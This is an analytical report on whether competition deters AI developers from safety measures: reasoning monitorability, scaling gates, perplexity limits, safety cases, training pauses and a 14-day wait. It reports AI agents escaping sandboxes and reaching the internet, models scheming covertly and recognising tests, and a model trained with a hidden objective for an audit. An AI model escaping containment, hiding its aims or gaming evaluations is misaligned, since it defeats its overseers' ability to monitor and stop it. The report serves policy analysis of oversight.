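Access to raw reasoning matters because outsiders often see only a summary. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing on some long hacking tasks. Developers have reason to be cautious about sharing raw reasoning, since rivals could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman would therefore give access only to governments, accredited researchers and similar groups.

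In September Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research asked developers to report how long a computation their models can carry out without readable intermediate steps, and to have outsiders verify it. Their proposal would not require anyone to keep reasoning readable. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind went further and want developers that move away from written reasoning to show first that this doesn't make their models harder to monitor.

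### Have rivals made any developer give it up?

Nothing published so far shows that a frontier developer has given up readable reasoning because of competition. Astra is the closest case. OpenAI has long monitored its models' reasoning and calls preserving that ability a core goal. Pachocki, Korbak and their co-authors urged developers to consider monitorability when deciding whether to release a model.

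It is less clear that OpenAI dropped or weakened the measure. Astra's monitorability fell, but Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not intend the model to write out less of its reasoning. OpenAI also extended its monitoring at the same time. It chose to release Astra after measuring the decline, but it has not said whether it had a more monitorable version of similar ability it could have released instead.

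The evidence about motive is even weaker. OpenAI did not mention rivals when it explained the decline. Shorter reasoning saves compute and pleases customers, so even a monopolist would want it. Competitive deterrence is therefore unproven for Astra on this report's scale.

The stronger claims about competition are plausible, but they are forecasts rather than accounts of decisions companies have already made. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* warns that OpenAI could have trained Astra to use many loops and limited the number for now, which would let it raise the number as soon as it needed to keep up with competitors. Davies and Bearman expect developers to hesitate to make sacrifices for monitorability without assurance that competitors will do the same. They also think that reasoning without text could bring large gains in efficiency and capability, in which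 case developers would give up more by not adopting it.

DeepSeek's language reward, however, is slight evidence that developers will keep reasoning readable under competition. The company accepted slightly worse coding results for more readable reasoning while it was trying to catch up with American developers. It did so because readers preferred the text, so the case shows only that a developer will accept a small loss in performance when customers value the result. Customers may value readable reasoning less if it doubles the price of a task.

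## Making further scaling conditional on interpretability or alignment results

A scaling gate requires a developer to obtain a particular alignment or interpretability result before starting a larger training run to produce a more capable model. It applies earlier than longer testing and readable reasoning, which help the developer check a model it has built or is building. Alignment is whether a model does what its developer intends, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Interpretability has become more important as models such as Astra do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

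### Looking inside a model

While a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. One simple tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. To build a probe for deception, researchers record a model's activations during many honest and dishonest answers and train the classifier to tell the two apart. They can then suppress the pattern the probe relies on. If the model's behaviour changes, the pattern probably helps cause that behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

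In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He did not promise that the company would stop training if it missed this target.

Anthropic had just tried its interpretability tools in a blind audit. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, some of them using interpretability tools. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

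Developers have since started to use interpretability on models they sell. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. By August 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system included classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token it writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security. This is progress, but a classifier mainly catches the kinds of misbehaviour it has learned from examples. None of these results measures the share of a model's problems that the tools miss, which developers would need to know to make further scaling conditional on interpretability.

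### The parts of a gate

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes an early design. Developers have their models tested for dangerous capabilities, and if one model fails, both its developer and the other developers pause the relevant work. They resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. To write such a rule, a developer or regulator has to settle five things:

- **The trigger** is the level of capability at which the rule applies. It should be measurable before the developer crosses it.
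- **The safety result** is what the developer must show, such as finding most of the flaws that outsiders have hidden in a model.
- **The judge** decides whether the developer has shown it. A research team that wants to start its next run is a poor choice.
- **The scope of the stop** may be all training, only runs above a certain size, or also the internal use of existing models.
- **The exit** is the way the stop ends, including what happens if nobody reaches the result.

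Developers also need a working way to stop a model. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central system in which OpenAI now gives each research task its own identifier. The software that runs a model requests permission before generating an answer, so staff can halt a task within 35 seconds by withdrawing permission. If Control Room fails, the software blocks all requests from frontier research. Any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification.

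### Compute and test scores as triggers

Training compute is the easiest trigger to check, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a run will need and an inspector can count chips. Lawmakers already use compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training.

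A fixed limit on training compute does not cap a model's ability, because better algorithms can produce the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years a developer just under the limit can train a model that would once have needed eight times as much compute. Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it reason for longer, which a limit on training compute does not prevent.

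Test scores measure ability more directly, but developers get the final scores only after training the model. Good tests also become obsolete quickly. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement as too permissive and hard to measure. It proposes instead a halt when models reach a time horizon of two months on METR's measure, with an independent body deciding when they have. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, but METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The independent body would therefore first need tasks more than 20 times as long.

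### Pachocki's proposal of November 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* contains his argument and the company's internal figures, which he gives as log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. If Pachocki used natural logarithms, as is usual, a value of L means that the model gave the right token a typical probability of e^(−L). (This "typical" value is a geometric mean.)

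| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Next range of concern | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates most of a model's abilities and that later training mainly brings them out. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which value, so he expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. He also expects models to be harder to audit and better at recognising tests. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

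He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He also wants developers to have agreed, by the time anyone first uses a model in the next range, on how to evaluate such models and how to attack one another's safety arguments.

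Pachocki did not propose 0.70 as the limit. He set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that he also did not specify what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. The proposal therefore offers a candidate trigger and a general kind of safety result, but most of the condition for further scaling still has to be designed.

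Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added some detail in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level, and the first level would focus on monitorability. They left enforcement and the role of governments open, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

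### How well perplexity would work

Perplexity has a practical advantage over test scores. Developers can usually forecast a large run's perplexity from smaller runs, so they could tell before starting whether the run would cross a limit.

Comparing companies is harder because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two models predict a 6,000-byte text equally well, but one splits it into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,000. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.76, the second has 0.76 × 1,500/2,000 = 0.57. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second model and allow the first. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token fixes this, giving both models about 0.27 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman,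 who leads Microsoft's AI division, has suggested this measure. All companies would also need to use the same test text, but Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's private code.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't reflect what developers achieve after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that teaching a model to reason doesn't lower its perplexity, although it drastically increases what the model can do. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the published graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A gate based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between them. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

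Perplexity could work as one of several triggers, alongside a limit on the compute used for reinforcement learning and a set of difficult tasks. PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. This is true, but it matters less here because a trigger only has to show that a model has become more capable.

Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but he decided that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this disadvantage. Competition did not deter Microsoft either, and it then published a value of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test text and tokens.

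### Audits and predictions as safety results

In a blind audit, outsiders plant flaws in copies of a model, and the developer's auditors try to find them. The outsiders know which flaws they planted, so they can count how many the auditors missed. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise on their own, and developers may prepare for the kinds of flaws they expect.

The judge could instead require researchers to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. For example, they might examine the activations from the start of 1,000 tasks, record the tasks in which they expect the model to exceed its permissions, and then let it finish. Overall accuracy would be a poor pass mark, because if the model exceeds its permissions in ten tasks, a researcher who always predicts good behaviour is right 99 per cent of the time but misses all ten. The judge should count the violations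 caught and the false alarms separately, and check whether the predictions are better than those of someone who reads only the text.

Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than either. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that new training had reduced covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in the company's o3 model. It warned that the improvement might be partly due to the model getting better at recognising tests. A rule that allowed further scaling only if covert actions were below 1 per cent would have let the company proceed, whether or not the model had become more honest.

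### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to industries where failures can kill people. A safety case is more flexible than a single pass mark because a developer could argue that a model is well aligned, that its containment is strong enough even if the model isn't well aligned, or both.

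OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities at each level make the argument hard to complete. Its guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI says developers should remove faulty tasks that reward cheating, stop work if a model recognises tests more often than a set limit, and use training checkpoints to attack their own containment. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.

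Several senior executives would judge each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The executives in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

Multiple vetoes help only if the reviewers judge independently. If each of three independent reviewers has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a fatal error, they will stop the run 88 per cent of the time. Three executives who read the same document and want the same model will stop it less often. More vetoes also cause more false stops. If each reviewer wrongly rejects a sound case 10 per cent of the time, three independent reviewers will reject 27 per cent of sound cases. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory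 Group may review decisions about safeguards, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees this process. The committee adds a layer of oversight above the executives, but it is not an outside reviewer.

Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, which may provide a more independent judge. He thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully implemented them, but isn't sure they would be enough.

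The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, while perplexity measures progress in pretraining. If developers adopted both of OpenAI's ideas, a perplexity limit could hold back the pretraining of a new base model, and a safety case could hold back the later training that turns it into a capable agent.

### A gate in numbers

Suppose a developer's next model will probably have a log-perplexity below 0.70, low enough that the developer must pass an auditing test before training it. An outside body plants a different flaw in each of ten copies of the current model, and the developer's auditors have four weeks to find them. If they find at least eight, the developer may start the larger training run. If not, the auditors improve their methods and try again with new flaws.

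Assume that good methods find 90 per cent of such flaws and inadequate ones find 60 per cent. The chance of finding at least k out of n flaws is:

P = Σ C(n, j) × fʲ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

Here f is the share of flaws the methods find on average, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j flaws from n. A false stop is when good methods fail the test by chance, and a false pass is when inadequate methods pass it by chance. The table also shows the average delay for a developer with good methods and the temporary revenue loss on the $20 billion release used earlier, assuming no other work overlaps with the audit.

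| Pass mark | False stops | False passes | Average delay | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 7% | 17% | 4.3 weeks | $1.7 billion |
| 9 of 10 | 26% | 5% | 5.4 weeks | $2.1 billion |
| 10 of 10 | 65% | 0.6% | 11.5 weeks | $4.4 billion |
| 16 of 20 | 4% | 5% | 4.2 weeks | $1.6 billion |

Raising the pass mark from eight to ten nearly eliminates false passes, but it also stops most developers whose methods are good. Planting 20 flaws instead of ten reduces both kinds of error. The audit then needs about twice as many auditors to finish in four weeks, but hiring them costs much less than a delay.

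A pass is also weaker evidence if the methods were unlikely to be good before the audit. If they had a one-in-five chance of being good, 42 per cent of passes are false with a pass mark of eight out of ten, and 18 per cent are false with a pass mark of 16 out of 20. While interpretability is immature, passing a short audit is therefore weak evidence.

Allowing retries weakens the gate further. A developer with inadequate methods has a 17 per cent chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 52 per cent chance of passing at least once in four. The judge should take earlier failures into account or require a longer test after each one.

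### When nobody can meet the criterion

The calculation assumes that good methods exist. If they don't, the developer must wait for research to produce them. The average wait is a year if the research has a 25 per cent chance of success each quarter, and five years if the chance is 5 per cent. If the criterion is impossible, or so vague that no judge could declare it met, the gate becomes an open-ended pause.

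Developers may be unable to meet a criterion such as "full understanding of the model." The same could prove true of Pachocki's example, since nobody knows whether a good successor to chain-of-thought monitoring is possible. A year's delay would cost $20 billion in temporary revenue losses in the example. During that year, rivals that kept the average pace would gain 14 points on Epoch AI's index, nearly twice the September gap between the leader and Meta.

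Some supporters of a gate may prefer that nobody build a more capable model if no one can show it is safe. But a designer who wants a conditional rule should say what happens if the research fails. The rule could require an outside review after a year, or let the developer proceed under much stricter containment. It should not simply expire on a fixed date, because a developer could then wait for that date without doing the research.

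### Anthropic's commitment to pause

From 2023 to 2026, Anthropic made its own scaling conditional on safety. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to follow the required safety procedures. Dangerous capabilities would trigger the requirement, adequate safeguards would satisfy it, and Anthropic would judge its own compliance. In announcing the policy, Anthropic wrote that the fourth safety level might depend on unsolved research, such as using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. It might therefore have had to pause without knowing how to meet the conditions for resuming.

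Version 3.0 removed the commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan's remark to TIME about competitors "blazing ahead" is the clearest public statement by a frontier developer that rivals influenced its decision to drop a safety measure.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic also argued that the science of evaluation was too immature to settle whether a model had crossed some thresholds. Its tests could no longer rule out danger but didn't prove it either. The company added that governments had done little and that a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. In place of the commitment, it promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

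Critics of the change, such as Calvin and Mowshowitz, have a point, since a commitment is most useful when it is hard to keep. But the tests were so inconclusive that the old rule could have made Anthropic pause unnecessarily or continue past the danger it had meant to avoid.

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition is much weaker than the one from 2023, because he named no test that would lead the company to that conclusion. Anthropic's share prospectus makes no stronger commitment. Mowshowitz quotes its statement that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

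### What a gate costs, and whether rivals prevent it

The cost of such a condition depends mainly on whether the developer can meet it while doing other necessary work. If auditors can examine an existing model while engineers prepare the next run, the cost is the auditors' pay and some compute, probably tens of millions of dollars. An audit that delays the run by four to 12 weeks costs about $1.6 billion to $4.4 billion on a $20 billion release, or a quarter of that on a $5 billion one. A condition that blocks scaling for a year costs $5 billion to $20 billion, not counting the loss from customers who leave for good.

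Some of the harm from stopping at a gate would remain even without rivals, because stopping would delay AI that can defend against other AI. Pachocki, quoted in Willison (2026), considers the need for such defences the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly. That need is smaller if every developer stops at the same level, because attackers' models then also improve more slowly. A shared gate would also prevent most of the loss of competitive position, which is why Altman and Brockman want common standards.

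Competition **likely** deterred Anthropic from keeping its commitment to pause. The company could stop a training run and had promised to do so, but it later withdrew the promise. Immature measurement methods can explain why it wanted vaguer thresholds, but not why the decision to pause should depend on its lead over rivals. A dangerous model is equally hard to recognise whether or not a rival is close behind. This explanation is likely rather than demonstrated because Kaplan's other argument, that one company's pause would not make the world safer, could also explain why pausing depends on the lead.

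It is unproven that competition deters developers from making further scaling conditional on interpretability results. No frontier developer is known to have promised to stop scaling until it reached a measured interpretability result, but nobody has yet shown how to measure one reliably enough for such a promise. OpenAI accepted a less demanding condition in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run to gather more evidence of alignment without knowing whether its rivals would wait.

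## Pausing training and delaying internal use of new models

OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on their most capable models several times in the second half of 2026, without having promised to stop at a particular point. OpenAI stopped training because its models had escaped from closed test environments. Anthropic's longest delay did not follow an incident, according to Amodei, who wanted better security and alignment before the company trained its next model.

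### Three kinds of delay

A developer can pause a training run by saving a checkpoint and resuming from it later. This loses little finished work, but staff have to find other uses for the chips at short notice. A pause that covers only training can also be too narrow, because a model that keeps escaping still has chances to escape if staff go on using it as a coding agent.

A developer can instead postpone a training run. Postponing usually costs less per week than an unexpected stop, because managers can assign the chips to other projects in advance. It is also harder to verify, because outsiders have nothing to observe before a run begins.

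Finally, a developer can finish a model on schedule but keep it out of research on its successors for a while. Researchers keep using the previous model, so their work slows but doesn't stop. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement and give staff time to examine the new model before it influences the next one. The restriction fails if researchers relabel their work to avoid it or use a late checkpoint before training officially ends.

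### The interruptions of 2026

| Developer | What came before | What stopped or moved | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | RL training of its latest models for deployment, and its largest planned RL run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by its models during tests | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Other training |
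| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Customers' use of released models |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Other research and model releases |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and shifted resources towards safety. The dates in the table come from the company's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI released Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run, so the pause did not stop its commercial work.

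Anthropic's pause that month was narrower. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments, which are simulated settings where a model acts and earns rewards. Pausing only the riskiest tasks costs much less than pausing all training, but it works only if the developer has correctly identified which tasks those are.

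By early September, Sam Altman was considering a pause coordinated with rival companies and discussed the idea at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI then paused alone on 20 September, 23 days after restarting its largest run, because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had evidently not closed every gap in its containment during the August pause.

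The second pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed both RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. In the meantime, the agents OpenAI used to test its barriers had escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments the company built in response.

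OpenAI later said the September pause had "a real competitive cost" but gave no figure (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). If the pause delayed a release by the full 11 days, and that release adds $20 billion a year, the temporary loss would be about $0.6 billion. At the average rate of progress, rivals would gain 0.4 points on Epoch AI's index in that time, half the September gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

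The true cost may be lower, because OpenAI was short of chips. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI could have used the chips freed by pausing training to serve some of those customers, but it has not said whether it did.

### Anthropic's six-week postponement

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". In the passage StanislavKrym reproduced on LessWrong, Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It needed the time mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

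Knowing only the months leaves a wide range of possible delays. A run moved from 1 November to 31 January would start 13 weeks late. For the $20 billion release used earlier, the temporary loss would be $2.3 billion for a six-week delay and $5 billion for a 13-week delay.

The postponement applied to one large training run, so smaller-scale research could continue. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The delayed model did not exist yet, although *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a public release. Anthropic had separately paused some releases and limited staff use of a finished frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

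According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already disclosed the postponement in its share prospectus of 26 October, where it said the reason was to better protect its weights from theft. This supports the claim that the company decided on the postponement before its shares began trading on 19 November, and before Amodei could use it to promote his legislative proposals.

As Tech Trenches objected, no outsider can check the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. An evaluator could settle the date by inspecting the company's dated plans for chips and staff, which would exist if a large run had been due in November.

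### The share price on the day

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher, at $106.45, on the day of Amodei's essay, WPXI reports. The rise is poor evidence that investors thought the delay harmless or welcomed it.

Investors could already have read about the delay in the prospectus. The shares were also already recovering. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that they had dipped below their $83 issue price the week before, but by WPXI's figures, they were at $91.88 before that day's rise. About half the rise came after early trading, on a day when index funds had to buy at the close. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic also announced that unreleased Claude models had helped develop an algorithm relevant to widely used encryption standards. On the same day, OpenAI called for common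 limits, which may have made investors less worried about Anthropic slowing down alone.

Even without these confounders, the effect would be hard to see. A loss of $2.3 billion is less than 3 per cent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised by selling only part of the company, so a 16 per cent move could easily hide it.

### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that for the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

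Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the wait is an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen it. He wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency increase it substantially.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes at length Amodei's case for a waiting period. He argues that recursive self-improvement has no natural boundary. AI companies have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, while a future model might build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. A waiting period sets a limit between these extremes without banning every use of AI in research. Amodei would combine it with a scaling gate set by law, which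 would also apply to deployment. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers such a gate to a cap on research compute because the gate gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

The exemption for safety work is the weak point of the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work, and that Amodei's essay names nobody to verify the wait or record which jobs used the new model. Some work would be hard to classify even in good faith. For example, the training that produced InstructGPT made the model both better behaved and more useful. Anthropic could partly address the objection with little effort by logging the model and purpose of every research job and showing the log to its embedded evaluators.

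### What the wait costs

If a new model makes research k times as fast as its predecessor did, a wait of w days costs:

lost progress = w × (1 − 1/k)

Suppose researchers work 1.2 times as fast with the new model as with the old one (k = 1.2). If the company waits 14 days before using the new model, its researchers do what they could have done in 14/1.2 = 11.7 days with it, so the company loses about 2.3 days of progress. It loses 10 days if it waits 60 days, and 15 days if it waits 90.

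| Speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

If the next release is worth $20 billion a year and slips by as many days as a wait sets development back, Anthropic's 14-day wait costs about $130 million per model at k = 1.2. The proposed legal wait would cost $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion. The six-week postponement sets development back 18 times as much as the 14-day wait.

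These figures are too high if staff would have waited anyway. If a company already needs a week to test a new model before researchers can use it, a two-week delay adds only one week, which halves the estimate. Safety research during the wait may also speed up later work, for instance by finding a fault that would have ruined the next training run.

Häggström objects that 14 days is far too short. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from being unable to stop its AI. Six waits would then give humanity 84 more days, and he considers even that optimistic. His figure assumes that research stops completely during each wait. At k = 1.2, six waits would delay development by only 14 days, so by his own standard the measure is even weaker than he says. But k would rise as AI did more of the research. If the old model could no longer contribute at all, k would be so large that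 a 14-day wait would delay development by the full 14 days. The wait therefore slows development only a little now, and would slow it most when AI could almost improve itself without people.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the best available evidence for a realistic value of k. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

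METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

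That measurement depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

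METR also had scores for models that outsiders could not test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 that excluded the newest models. Outsiders who see only released models could therefore miss part of the acceleration.

METR's doubling compares two periods, while k compares a model with its predecessor, so the doubling has to be converted. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If research became twice as fast over one year, AI alone would then have made it 1.8 times as fast. If three successive models contributed equally, each made research about 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor did, so a k of 1.2 is plausible.

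With more models, each step is smaller but the waits are more frequent, and the yearly loss hardly changes. If G is the factor by which AI speeds up research each year, a permanent waiting rule makes the company work at the speed it would have reached w days earlier:

lost days per year = 365 × (1 − G^(−w/365))

| METR's overall speed-up | AI's part (G) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
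|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 | 3 days a year | 13 days a year | 19 days a year |
| 2 times | 1.8 | 8 days a year | 34 days a year | 49 days a year |
| 3 times | 2.6 | 13 days a year | 53 days a year | 77 days a year |

Anthropic's voluntary wait thus delays its progress by three days to two weeks a year. The legal wait could delay each developer by more than two months, enough to lose most of a typical American lead if its rivals do not wait too.

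Staff surveys would give a much higher value of k. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, that makes k equal to 2. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and an individual's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. For example, if half of the time a project takes without AI goes into work that AI can speed up, and the rest into waiting for experiments, speeding up the first half by a factor of 12 instead of six makes the whole project only 8 per cent faster.

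METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so progress in messier work may be slower.

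METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) extends the trend and suggests that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

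When AI progress is faster, a pause of the same length gives up more capability gains. But faster progress also gives safety teams less time to prepare for each new level of ability, which is an argument for pausing.

### Does competition rule out pausing alone?

AI companies can pause alone for short periods despite competition. OpenAI stopped for 11 days and Anthropic postponed a run for at least six weeks, each without a promise from the other to do the same.

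OpenAI's pauses are the weaker evidence, because even a company that cared only about its market position might have paused until it had fixed its containment. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another escape could have brought lawsuits or government action.

Anthropic had more choice, and it warned investors that pauses could leave it behind its competitors. But the timing was favourable. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn. OpenAI's two main pauses add up to about 25 days, compared with Anthropic's six weeks, so Anthropic may have lost less than three weeks relative to its closest rival.

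Competition likely shortened Anthropic's waiting period. The company could wait 60 days and wants the law to require everyone to do so, but it voluntarily waits only 14. Häggström says this is because Anthropic is unwilling to act without guarantees from OpenAI and other competitors. A company might also start with a short trial to learn which research the rule disrupts, and Anthropic says it may extend the wait. If it does so while rivals have no such rule, the case that competition deterred it from waiting longer will be weaker.

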